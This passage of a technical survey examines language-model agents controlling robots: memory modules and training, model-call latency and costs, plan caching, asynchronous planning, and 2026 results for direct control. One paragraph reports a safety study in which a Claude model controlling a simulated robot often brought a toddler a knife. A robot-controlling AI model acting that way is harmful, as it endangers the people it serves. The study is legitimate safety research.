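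| Training | Basic memory | ReAct, basic memory | ReAct, Dynamic Cheatsheet | ReAct, MemoryBank | ReAct, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.07 | 0.00 | −2.89 | 2.90 | 3.36 |
| GRPO | 5.80 | 5.62 | 5.02 | 4.03 | 4.79 |
| SUPO | 5.48 | 5.83 | 8.27 | 7.07 | 6.57 |

Training with either GRPO or SUPO turned a loss into a profit. Each of the three richer memories gave a lower profit than the basic one with GRPO, but a higher profit with SUPO.

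The likely reason is that a model trained by reinforcement learning adapts to the form of its input. The GRPO version had learned to choose actions from one kind of prompt, and a new memory filled that prompt with unfamiliar material. The SUPO version, by contrast, had already learned to act on condensed history. Fine-tuned controllers have a similar problem when a planner rewords their instructions. In ARC, too, the robot learned to use written reasons by training on them.

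Some of the differences are only a dollar or two an hour, so the exact ranking of the memories is uncertain. The GRPO version earned its highest profit, 7.87, with an added debate among several copies of the model that kept the basic memory, but it could not use a new form of history well. Chen and colleagues recommend training a policy together with the modules it will use later.

### Losing track of the task

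In one ALFRED task, the agent had to put two pillows on a sofa. It placed the first, saw it there, and mistook it for the second. It then repeatedly picked the pillow up and put it down.

A simple check would not catch this loop, because every grasp and placement succeeded. The fault is also hard to locate. The memory contained the earlier placement, the camera showed a real pillow, and the reasoning followed sensibly from the mistaken idea that this pillow still had to be moved. The rule that separates planners from executors by their response to error signals doesn't help, since there were no error signals. Counting the pillows on the sofa after each placement would have exposed the lack of progress.

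Chen and colleagues found that the agent had misunderstood its own history in 43.8% of ALFRED failures and 28.9% of MiniGrid failures. The rate was much lower in the other two benchmarks, at 10.6% in DeliveryBench and 6.2% in RoboTHOR, although they describe the problem as a pattern across the benchmarks. DeliveryBench agents failed more often because of poor strategy, badly specified commands or mistakes with numbers. In RoboTHOR, the largest categories were getting stuck and misjudging distance.

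Another ALFRED task was to cool some bread in the fridge and then put it on the countertop. Both agents put the bread in the fridge, but one then declared the task finished. The other, whose memory recorded each change of state, kept track of what remained to be done, so it took the bread out again and carried it towards the countertop.

### Replaceable, but not separable in a test

Typed interfaces make a module easy to replace, but its effect can still depend on the other modules. Dynamic Cheatsheet was the worst of the three richer memories for the untrained Qwen3-4B but the best for the version trained with summaries, so a team that chose among them by testing before training would have rejected it.

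The same caution applies to a module that seems unimportant. Removing the planner from *OPEx* lowered performance by only five points, but the agent often couldn't find the objects in its plans. The planner might have mattered more with perfect perception, but Shi and colleagues did not test that combination.

Testing every combination of modules is rarely practical. AgentSpec supports eight reasoning methods, 18 kinds of memory and three kinds of reflection. With the option of no reflection, there are 576 combinations for each model and benchmark. Separate tests can still rule out a plainly broken module, such as a vision system that can't recognise a fork. To choose among working modules, engineers need to test them with the model, other modules and kind of task that the finished robot will have, and repeat the test when any of these changes.

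## Model calls, delay and money

A check after each grasp, a written memory and a message to a partner can all make an agent more reliable, but they often require extra requests to a language model. The number of these model calls in one task is

calls = agents × decisions per agent × calls per decision.

Suppose Alice and Bob each make 60 decisions while putting away groceries. Each decision takes three calls: one to draft a message, one to reason about the next plan, and one to pick an option from the list, for a total of 2 × 60 × 3 = 360 calls. If they draft a message only in the 20% of decisions where they send one, the average drops to 2.2 calls per decision and the total to 264. If the language model had to plan every primitive action, with ten actions per decision and three calls per action, the total would rise to 3,600.

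If each call took five seconds and both agents worked at the same time, each agent would wait 15 minutes in the first case, 11 minutes in the second and two and a half hours in the third. Providers charge by the token, so the price also depends on the length of the calls.

### Fourteen systems on the clock

In April 2025, Wan and colleagues published timings of 14 modular systems but no end-to-end models. Five of the systems were single agents, four were teams with one central planner, and five were teams in which each agent planned for itself. The systems used GPT-4 or smaller Llama-class models, so the timings are for models now several generations old.

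One step took 10 to 30 seconds on average, and a whole task took 10 to 40 minutes, with CoELA taking 18. Language-model modules caused 70.2% of the delay on average. In CoELA, planning took 36.5% of the time, drafting messages 16.1% and selecting an action 10.3%.

If language models caused 70.2% of a system's delay, instant model responses would make the system at most 3.4 times faster (1 / 0.298). The limit is lower for systems that spend a larger share of their time executing movements. RoCo, which plans paths for several robot arms, spent 49.4% of its time on execution, so instant responses could at best about halve its total time. Execution took 38.1% of the time in DaDu-E and 24.1% in EmbodiedGPT.

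Wan and colleagues also removed modules from six of the systems to see what each one contributed.

| Module | Share of delay | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection (checks whether an action worked) | 8.61% on average | Success fell by 33.3%, and tasks took 1.88 times the steps |
| Memory | Not given separately, but retrieval slows as memory grows | Success fell by 27.7%, and tasks took 1.61 times the steps |
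| Communication | 16.1% in CoELA, for drafting messages | Little change |
| Execution | Up to 49.4% (RoCo) | Tasks failed at the step limit |

Reflection probably saved time as well as preventing failures. Without it, each step would take about 9% less time, but a task would need 1.88 times as many steps, so it would take about 1.7 times as long if nothing else changed the time per step.

Communication brought much less benefit for the delay it added. CoELA's agents drafted a message at every step but sent one in only 20% of steps. If all drafts take equally long, about 13% of CoELA's total delay went into drafting messages that were never sent. Wan and colleagues suggest that much of the dialogue was redundant and that GPT-4 was poor at working out other agents' intentions. These teams consisted only of programs, and CoELA's messages had mattered more when its partner was a person.

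An extra call may also help less in an agent that already works well. When Chen and colleagues added a reflection step to their delivery agents, weak combinations of reasoning and memory gained a lot and strong ones gained less. With one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, combinations that used similar numbers of tokens earned very different profits, and some that used more tokens added little profit.

### When a smaller model takes longer

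Wan and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Llama-3.1-8B running on a local machine. The local model generally answered faster, but its plans were worse, so the agents needed more steps and whole tasks took longer. For example, if a smaller model cut the time per step from 20 seconds to 12 but raised the number of steps from 50 to 100, the task would take 1,200 seconds instead of 1,000.

*AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) found the same pattern with newer models. On 36 household transport tasks for a team of different robots, GPT-5 completed 35 in 3.4 hours for $9.30. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, completed nine in 10.5 hours for $2.40. Each completed task cost about 27 cents with either model, even though GPT-5 nano was far cheaper per token.

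Training can reverse this result. In *RA-RT*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a planner with 9 billion parameters on 55,412 decisions by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The first version was slow, taking a median of 596 seconds per simulated task. The researchers then let it practise while the larger model corrected its decisions. They paused the simulation during each correction so that the robot would not move on before the advice arrived.

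With this training, faster text generation and better safeguards, the median fell to 46.7 seconds, compared with 59.5 for the larger model in the same system. The small planner completed 92.1% of tasks and the larger one 93.3%. The gap was wider on real robots, where the small planner succeeded in 37 of 60 trials and the larger one in 48. Most of the difference came from folding boxes, which the training data hardly covered. The small planner succeeded at this in one of ten trials and the larger one in seven.

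The amount of reasoning before each answer can matter as much as model size. *REVECA* (2024) reports that GPT-4o mini took 8.1 seconds to plan when it reasoned step by step, and about one second when it did not. In Hu and colleagues' tests, skipping this reasoning hurt the smallest planner much more than a larger one.

### Prompts that grow

A call late in a task usually costs more than an early one because its prompt is longer. Wan and colleagues found that planning and communication modules kept retrieving more history, which often repeated the same events. In teams, each agent's prompt also included what the others had just written.

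Suppose the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and each decision adds 100. The sixtieth prompt then has 6,900 tokens, and the 60 prompts together have 237,000, almost four times the 60,000 they would have if the prompt did not grow. For long tasks, doubling the number of decisions nearly quadruples the total number of tokens.

In Wan and colleagues' tests, storing more past steps still generally raised success and reduced the number of steps, but performance declined slightly when the prompt contained the complete history. They suggest keeping fixed facts, such as the layout of the home, separate from a short record of recent events.

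Adding agents makes the prompts even longer. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulated navigation, where a language model revised the plan during the task.

| Agents | Tokens per call | Seconds per call | After pruning: tokens | After pruning: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,847 | 2.34 | 823 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 12,847 | 9.87 | 3,421 | 4.23 |
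| 8 | 38,924 | 29.67 | 9,234 | 11.23 |

With eight times as many agents, each prompt was almost 14 times as long. Pruning removed about three quarters of the tokens. With eight agents, the success rate was 80% with the full prompt, 79% when a trained network chose which tokens to keep, and 65% when the program removed the same number of tokens at random.

Wan and colleagues found that calls and tokens increased in proportion to the number of agents under a central planner, but with the square of that number when the agents planned separately. If every agent must answer every other, two agents need two exchanges per round and eight need 56. The agents often repeated earlier suggestions or proposed the same action. Success in these teams rose at first as agents joined, then declined. Under a central planner it fell sharply, because one model had to coordinate everyone. Wan and colleagues propose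 a compromise where nearby agents share a planner and only the groups communicate with each other, but they did not test it.

### Asking less often

The simplest way to save calls in CoELA is to have the agent decide whether to send a message before writing it. *ReCA* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2025) used this order in a system for faster cooperation, and Kim and colleagues adopted it for their own version of CoELA. The planner can then no longer consider a message's exact wording when deciding whether to send it, but this seems a small loss because CoELA's agents sent so few of their drafts.

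One plan can also cover many actions. In CoELA, one plan already covers a whole walk, which A* carries out. Hu and colleagues recommend four to eight seconds between planner decisions for the same purpose. Wan and colleagues suggest that agents still planning one action at a time should plan several consecutive actions at once. The risk is that the plan becomes outdated before the robot finishes it.

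Liu and colleagues' controller, BRACE, limits how often an agent replans. It normally allows a new plan only if something has triggered a request, enough steps have passed since the last call, and the current plan has run for a minimum time. Repeated failures override these limits. On a real robot arm that picked up fruit, BRACE with prompt pruning reduced the number of new plans from 3.4 to 1.9 per attempt and raised success from 24% to 40%. A robot that planned only once succeeded 8% of the time, so some replanning helped. The test changed both the timing of the calls and the length of the prompts, so it doesn't show which change helped more.

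Liu and colleagues also warn that success rates can hide late plans. In one simulated navigation test, every task succeeded although 85.5% of planner calls missed a deadline of 2.5 seconds. With BRACE and pruning, only 4.7% missed it. The 95th-percentile call time fell from 2.68 seconds to 2.50, and this small gain in speed was enough to bring most calls under the deadline. In a simulated traffic test with eight agents, the 95th-percentile call time fell much further, from 8.5 seconds to 1.6.

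### Reusing familiar plans

Many decisions follow a pattern. In Kim and colleagues' recordings of GPT-5 agents, "put into container" followed "go grasp target" 59.7% of the time. Their system, AgenticCache, stores such pairs and uses them to choose the next plan without waiting for a language model. It first rules out pairs that don't fit the current state, such as the number of objects the agent is holding, and then scores the rest by

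score = C × I.

C is the number of times the new plan has followed the previous one. I is the fraction of times the language model confirmed the new plan when it was a candidate. Suppose "put into container" has followed a grasp 12 times and has a confirmation rate of 0.5, while "carry to the bed" has followed it 8 times and has a rate of 0.9. The scores are 6 and 7.2, so the agent carries the object to the bed.

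Meanwhile, a language model generates its own answer in the background. If the answer matches what the agent has done, the program strengthens the stored pair and doesn't call the model again until the current plan ends. If it differs, the program corrects the pair and switches to the model's plan if the agent can carry it out. In a test on TDW-MAT, success was 70.7% with the complete system and 24% with a fixed set of stored pairs, which the program could not correct.

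Kim and colleagues compared AgenticCache with two other ways to reduce waiting. One requests the next plan while the agent is carrying out the current one. The other lets a small model choose provisional actions, which a larger model checks afterwards. The table gives totals for 44 TDW-MAT tasks with GPT-5.

| Method | Success | Hours | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoELA, waiting for each plan | 90.2% | 41.3 | 5.8 million | $40.50 |
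| Next plan requested early | 89.3% | 43.7 | 10.4 million | $71.90 |
| Small model drafts, GPT-5 checks | 80.9% | 36.4 | 13.5 million | $39.90 |
| AgenticCache | 88.6% | 22.3 | 4.1 million | $27.70 |

CoELA took 56 minutes and cost 92 cents per task. Language-model planning still took more than 70% of the running time across Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, so newer models had not removed the bottleneck that Wan and colleagues described. Requesting plans early nearly doubled token use and saved no time, because many of the plans were out of date by the time the agent was ready for them. Provisional actions saved some time but lowered success, because a robot that went to the wrong room had to go back.

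AgenticCache reduced delay by 65% and token use by 50% on average across four benchmarks and three models. Kim and colleagues also report that success rose by 22% on average, but two-thirds of that gain came from the two smaller models on one puzzle game. On TDW-MAT, success fell by one to four points with every model.

The method suits routine work best. On a cooking benchmark with more varied plans, the agents found a usable stored plan less than half the time. Two agents that each follow a sensible habit can also end up competing for the same tool, such as the cutting board. The background model can often correct this, but it sometimes takes several steps to do so.

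### Planning while the robot moves

If a planner takes P seconds and the movement takes M, a robot that waits for each plan needs P + M seconds per decision. If it plans the next movement during the current one, it needs only the larger of the two. With P = 5 and M = 8, the time falls from 13 seconds to 8. This overlap can at most halve the time per decision.

RA-RT improved on that limit. With the same planner and safeguards, asynchronous scheduling (planning during movement) reduced the median time per task from 158.5 to 60.0 seconds and raised completion from 80.2% to 86.8%. Part of the extra gain probably comes from queueing several skills after one call. For example, while the robot carries a cup to a tray, the planner can queue the commands to release the cup and lift the gripper.

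The planner may queue a skill only if it already has all the details and the executor can check the starting condition on its own. For example, if the exact place for the cup depends on a view from above the tray, the planner has to wait for that view before queuing the placement. When a queued skill's condition holds, the executor starts it within 4 milliseconds, whereas a model call takes about 1.4 seconds. If the cup slips, the executor stops the movement, clears the queue and alerts the planner at once. On real robots, the DeepSeek planner succeeded in 31 of 60 trials when it waited for each skill to finish and in 48 of 60 with asynchronous scheduling.

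Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026) found in *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* that planning while the robot moved saved money but lowered success. Their system, ARP-Agent, combines a 32-billion-parameter planner, a learned controller and hand-written movements.

| Planner on RoboLab-120 | Success | Calls per task | Tokens per task | Planner cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
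| Robot waits | 47.2% | 13.7 | 132,000 | $0.0221 |
| Robot keeps moving | 43.9% | 9.2 | 35,000 | $0.0066 |
| Robot keeps moving, planner delay doubled | 41.4% | 5.8 | 22,100 | $0.0042 |
| Robot keeps moving, planner delay quadrupled | 35.5% | 4.0 | 15,200 | $0.0029 |

The two studies probably disagree because they treated planning time differently. RA-RT's simulator ran in real time, so a robot that waited for its planner used up its time limit. In Dey and colleagues' test, the simulator stopped while the waiting robot's planner was working, so slow planning didn't use up any of that robot's time. RA-RT's test is closer to a real kitchen.

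Delayed plans still have a drawback. In the asynchronous version of ARP-Agent, a new plan was typically 9.6 seconds old when it took effect. The program removes steps that the robot has already completed, but it can't supply information that the planner never received. On a benchmark of longer tasks, success was 36.1% when the robot waited and 28.4% when it kept moving, and the moving robot completed none of the tasks with eight to ten subgoals.

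Most of the saving came from shorter prompts. The asynchronous planner made a third fewer calls, and each call used about 3,800 tokens instead of 9,600 because the planner received a fresh summary and returned a complete plan. The waiting planner received a growing conversation and returned one action at a time. A waiting planner could also use the shorter format, so planning during movement doesn't account for the whole difference.

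### What end-to-end design costs instead

A flat policy has no planner to call, and most of the time and money it requires goes into collecting demonstrations and training the model beforehand. RT-2's demonstrations took 17 months to collect, while AgenticCache needed one to four practice episodes per benchmark to fill its store of plans, and could also start with none. This comparison favours AgenticCache because it leaves out the earlier work of building the skills that its plans use.

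If the extra data and training cost F and removing the planner saves a fee of f per task, the investment pays for itself after F / f tasks. Suppose F is $100,000. CoELA with GPT-5 cost 92 cents per task, so breaking even would take about 109,000 tasks. The asynchronous ARP-Agent cost 0.66 cents per task, so breaking even would take about 15 million. When planning is this cheap, the fee alone is a weak reason to remove the planner.

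Many two-level robots have both kinds of cost, because their controller is a trained VLA. The planner's fee is then worth paying only if it helps the robot complete more tasks. ARP-Agent's controller succeeded 25.2% of the time alone and 43.9% with the asynchronous planner, better perception and hand-written movements. That is about 19 more successes per 100 tasks for 66 cents in planner fees, or 3.5 cents per extra success. These figures cover only the planner's tokens, not the other models or the hardware, which could easily cost more.

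A learned controller also has to run on or near the robot. ARP, the controller in ARP-Agent, sends 15 commands a second and computes new ones after every eight, so its action network runs 225 times in a two-minute task. These runs incur no fees, but the robot needs a graphics processor on board or a fast, reliable connection to one nearby. Dey and colleagues used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, for their trials with a real arm. RA-RT's planner also ran on a single workstation card, so a modular robot that avoids API fees needs similar hardware.

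This requirement limits the size of the model, so ARP splits the work. A VLM with 3 billion parameters interprets the scene about twice a second, and a much smaller network combines its latest result with current images. ARP succeeded in 23.4% of simulated tasks when the VLM's result was about half a second old. Success fell to 9.9% when the result was two to four seconds old, which was beyond the delays used in training. Training can therefore prepare a controller for a short delay, but a large model that takes several seconds to run would be too slow for this role.

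Direct control by a general-purpose model doesn't require collecting robot demonstrations, but the reported fee for GPT-6 Astra is $1.96 per successful task.

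## Language models that control robots directly

Until September 2026, few language models controlled a robot well enough for the price per successful task to be a useful measure. Some of the best evidence came from a study that Berman and colleagues at Anthropic published on 9 July. Their results support the premise that language models control movement badly, but also show that movement was only part of the problem.

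### Anthropic's tests in July 2026

Claude Mythos Preview had the best result with direct control of a simulated arm, completing 5.5% of kitchen tasks. The models received images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but no object coordinates.

Newer models got further before they failed. Claude Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the target object much more often than Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks, because it made fewer mistakes.

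Much of the difficulty was judging where objects were. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor, a small red X on the gripper's camera image. A model could move the X and look up which object was under it and how far away that object was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%, although the movement commands stayed the same. Depth maps and coloured object outlines made little difference. Older Claude models did better with a written description of the scene than with the images, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the description. The newer models evidently got more spatial detail from images.

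The models did far better when they supervised a VLA, MolmoAct, and could accept, adjust or replace each movement it proposed. On familiar tasks, Mythos Preview reduced the VLA's performance more than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did, because it overruled the VLA too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do by itself, Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant share.

A language model can also fail for reasons other than walking. No model completed a loop of an office corridor on a real four-legged robot. Some missed the turning, and others treated the turn as complete when it was not. In another run, Opus 4.6 recognised a rubbish bin but misjudged it as safely out of the way. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

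### GPT-6 Astra on real arms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *GPT-6 Astra* presents it as the leading model for computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, a list that does not include robotics. According to Williams, the model's skill at 3D design made people wonder whether it could also control robots. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, which it did impressively by the fifth attempt.

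*RoboDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark for general-purpose robot policies that uses both simulated and real robots. Some tasks, such as inserting a part, require such precision that a small error in the path ruins the attempt. Eight other tasks set new goals that require skills found in the training data only in different contexts. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly led the benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5 and MolmoAct2. It specified the gripper's positions itself instead of giving instructions to a VLA.

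Robocurve, a start-up that builds evaluations on real robots, tested the model on a pair of robot arms. According to 机器之心's Chinese news article *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), the model received images from three cameras and the state of the arms at each step, then set a target for each gripper. Inverse kinematics turned these targets into joint angles.

GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 8. But GPT-6 Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 trials. It often found the piece, grasped its knob and carried it to the slot, then failed in the last few millimetres.

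*GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) lists Robocurve's prices as $0.94 per run for GPT-6 Astra and $2.12 for Fable 5.1. If those prices apply to the block task, each success cost about $1 with GPT-6 Astra and $5.30 with Fable 5.1. At GPT-6 Astra's price per run, each correctly placed puzzle piece would cost $9.40. The price per success therefore depends at least as much on the task as on the model.

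*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several ways of using GPT-6 Astra on another two-armed robot. In a test of choosing the right object, the model succeeded in 90% of attempts when it controlled the movements from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it chose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier test. The competence premise predicts the opposite, since choosing from a list leaves the movements to other software. However, the model used text descriptions to choose from the list, so it may have lacked information that the images contained. Direct control cost about $5 per attempt and required adjustments for the model's delay.

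*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports tests on 12 benchmarks, including ones for humanoids, mobile robots and robotic hands. To find the model's upper limit, the researchers let it study training examples and gave it up to ten times the usual number of steps. They conclude that it is largely competent at controlling bodies, but that fast, reliable use outside benchmarks is still some way off. The extra steps matter when comparing it with VLAs, because a robot in a kitchen would not usually have ten times as long to finish a task.

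### The position in late November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, tested it on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for real two-armed robots with 30 trials per task. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese news article, reports an average success rate of 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. A full test has 480 trials, so a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The new model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. No earlier model had unfolded the T-shirt in 143 valid attempts.

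A humanoid has to walk and use two hands, which makes it a harder test than a pair of fixed arms. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated test on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model works as a coding agent that can write and run programs. It practises each of ten tasks five times and keeps only its notes and code. Then it makes ten scored attempts, each in a new room with new task details. Full success scores 100, and partial progress earns partial credit.

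| Model | Score | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. It succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Every other model also walked to its goal every time. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

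The perfect results for walking are surprising because no model in Anthropic's tests could get a G1 up from the floor. Since even the weaker models never failed at walking, a ready-made walking controller probably kept the robot on its feet. The dishwasher and laundry tasks depend much more on the hands, and the models had to work out more of the hand movements themselves.

### Checking Playground's index

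Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) appeared two days before the humanoid results. Playground combines many benchmarks into one rating per model, and its two highest-rated systems are now language models, ahead of every dedicated robot model. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its odds of getting the higher score on the same benchmark are

10^(d/400).

GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2,051, about 800 points above the VLA π0, so its odds of beating π0 are roughly 100 to 1. Playground calculates that the leading model's odds against π0 doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled about every five weeks since September.

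Playground sells evaluations, so it benefits if robot developers believe that the field is moving fast. Other tests support the direction of its findings. Success on Ember-0 doubled in two months, and Artificial Analysis placed the same two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, first and second. But the humanoid test ranks only language models, so it can't confirm that they have overtaken dedicated robot models.

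The five-week doubling time is less certain. The lead was near 20 to 1 before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together added 281 points in eight days, which multiplied the odds by five. The trend is fitted to less than three months of data, with this large jump near the end, so the next few models could easily change it.

The index also measures which model scores higher, so a model can win nearly every comparison while failing most of its tasks. On the hardest real-robot tasks in RoboDojo, the best language model finishes about one in ten. Playground reports about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees per completed task. These figures include failed attempts, so a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs $11.50.

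That arithmetic also explains Playground's forecast. If the recent pace continues for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten of these tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. All of the savings would come from failing less often, since each attempt would be no faster or cheaper. At the slower two-year pace, the model would finish about a quarter of the tasks, for roughly $46 each.

Performance may be improving fastest on precision tasks. Playground found no measurable progress on them between August 2025 and August 2026, but found that the leader's odds rose 21-fold over the next three months. GPT-6 Astra's successors may therefore have less trouble with the puzzle piece.

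### Robots without a trained action model

Good results with direct control have led some researchers to remove the VLA from systems that used to need one. In many humanoids, a VLM interprets the scene, a VLA produces commands, and a whole-body controller carries them out. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Caltech and Stanford ask whether the VLA is still necessary. In their system, GPT-6 Astra directly calls skills for walking to a place, picking up and putting down objects, and opening drawers.

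The robot, a real Unitree G1, explores the kitchen before its first task. GPT-6 Astra chooses where it should go, and the robot records video, camera images and laser scans. The model then uses the recordings to build a digital copy of the room. When someone later asks for their medicine, which is out of view, the system finds the right drawer from stored images. The robot opens the drawer with its right hand, hands over the medicine, and throws away a spoiled carton with its left hand. A vision-language-action model that receives only recent images would have no record of the drawer.

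The skills still contain a good deal of control. To open a drawer, the robot lines up with the handle by sight, hooks it and walks backwards. Each skill can retry locally and reports its result to the language model. In SayCan, a language model similarly chose from a list of skills, but GPT-6 Astra also picks the target in the image and can consult a map.

The evidence for HomeBody is mainly filmed demonstrations, including the medicine task and one where the robot tidies a kitchen. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) notes that the videos run at many times normal speed and that the tasks take a long time. The demonstrations show that a humanoid can do these chores without a VLA, but not how often it would succeed.

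*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for a related design. The language model sends short commands such as "move forward by 12.20mm", along with rotations and gripper openings. A fixed program checks each command, turns it into motion and reports what the arm actually did. One model plans subgoals, proposes movements, watches for problems, checks results and summarises what has happened. It continues watching and summarising in the background while the robot moves.

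Li and colleagues chose Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as the default model because it is fast. They tested the system on LIBERO-PRO, which adds modified versions of LIBERO tasks.

| System | Original tasks | All changed tasks | Objects moved | New task | Time per original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotorMind | 66.7% | 53.8% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 223 s |
| π0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO | 98.3% | 63.3% | 36.7% | 23.3% | 5.9 s |
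| π0.5, not fine-tuned on LIBERO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.3 s |
| CaP-X, up to ten rounds of code | 13.3% | 19.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 346 s |

The fine-tuned π0.5 is much better than MotorMind at the tasks it trained on and about 38 times as fast. It also performs well when instructions are reworded or objects look different, which is why its average on changed tasks is higher. MotorMind does better when the objects have moved or the task is new. π0.5 would therefore suit a robot that repeats one job, while MotorMind might suit a robot that receives a different request each time, if slower operation is acceptable.

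On a real robot arm, MotorMind placed objects correctly in 114 of 120 trials. In half of the trials, a person moved or replaced something after the robot had started. Removing the ability to revise the plan cut success in simulation from 66.7% to 36.7%, and removing the planning role cut it to zero. Planning was therefore still a separate and necessary step, even though the same model also chose the movements.

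### What still lies beneath the model

In each of these systems, the language model makes only some of the decisions. The following table shows how each system divides them, and also includes an experiment that removed almost every layer below the model.

| System | Decided by the language model | Decided by something else |
|---|---|---|
| Robocurve's arms | Where each gripper goes, how it turns and whether it opens | Joint angles |
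| MotorMind | The direction and distance of each short movement | Whether a command is valid, and how the arm carries it out |
| HomeBody | Which skill to use, and on what | Walking, reaching and retries within a skill |
| Artificial Analysis' humanoid | What code to write and run | Actions chosen by that code, and probably balance |
| Four-legged robot with direct joint control | A target for every joint, 50 times per simulated second | Only how the motors reach each target |

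机器之心 describes the last experiment, in which GPT-6 Astra made a simulated Unitree Go1 walk. The simulator paused during every model call, and 250 calls produced about five seconds of walking. In another test, Li and colleagues found that the same model took an average of 8.7 seconds per answer. At that speed, the 250 calls would have taken about 36 minutes. The model could choose workable joint positions, but a real robot would have fallen over long before the second answer arrived.

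Inverse kinematics does much less than a VLA and doesn't need to recognise a block or a bowl, so Robocurve's results contradict the claim that a language model can't choose movements. HomeBody's skills leave much more to the lower layer, so its demonstrations are better evidence that a separate VLA is unnecessary than that a language model can control a humanoid's body.

### One large model, or a lower boundary

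Roboticists disagree about the future of this approach. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that it is "totally possible to have one large model" that both reasons and acts well. Zeyu Shen, at Princeton, expects that GPT-6 Astra will not "just take over everything", because it is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Haoxiang You, at Yale, called the model "not very useful" at present but said its abilities had shocked people.

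Zhang's view fits the trend in success rates. In MotorMind, replacing the default model with GPT-6 Sol raised success on the original tasks from 66.7% to 83.3%, with no change to the control software. Switching to a better general-purpose model can improve a robot built this way, whereas a VLA needs new training to improve.

These gains may not come from general ability alone. Playground compared language models' robot ratings with their scores on 13 coding benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, and Fable 5.2's was 190 points higher. General intelligence scores didn't explain the gap either. Playground believes the companies are now fine-tuning their models for robots, but acknowledges that public results can't establish the cause. If Playground is right, the newest models are becoming more like very large VLAs. Their success would then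 support training one model for both reasoning and control, but it wouldn't show that robot data is unnecessary.

A single model would also have to reason as well when controlling a robot as it does in text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models had almost no trouble when the situations were described in writing. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the results suggest that a planner's performance in text can overstate how good its judgement will be in a robot.

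Shen's objections are mainly about time. On 240 questions about robot scenes, GPT-6 Astra chose the right type of next action 60% of the time and took 8.7 seconds per answer. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next took 0.28 seconds but was right only 36% of the time. Designers currently have to give up accuracy to get speed, and the models small enough to run on board a robot are usually among the less accurate.

Even so, a fast language model can handle some sudden changes. MotorMind succeeded at 80% of tasks with objects on a moving conveyor, compared with 40% for MolmoAct2, although there were only five such tasks. If the background check detects a problem, the program finishes the current movement before cancelling the remaining commands. That may be soon enough for a block on a slow belt, but a glass that falls one metre reaches the floor in 0.45 seconds, before Qwen3.8-Flash-Next could answer a second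 question.

Zhang's prediction is already close to true for a fixed arm in a still scene, where one model can choose both the goal and the movements if delays are acceptable. Controlling legs and responding to falling objects still require a fast lower layer, and delicate contact may too. 机器之心 reports that Physical Intelligence could easily get a general robot model to pick up a screwdriver, but the model needed further trial-and-error training on the robot to align the screwdriver quickly with a tiny screw.

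A language model can also write the fast layer itself, so a separate robotics team doesn't have to supply it. In Anthropic's tests, all the models struggled to control a simulated four-legged robot directly, but many could write a program that controlled it well. Artificial Analysis lets models keep the code they write during practice, so the same model can make the slow decisions and write the program that makes the fast ones. The limits of this approach depend on whether models can write programs to handle things that bend, slip or tangle. So far, no model has got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine.
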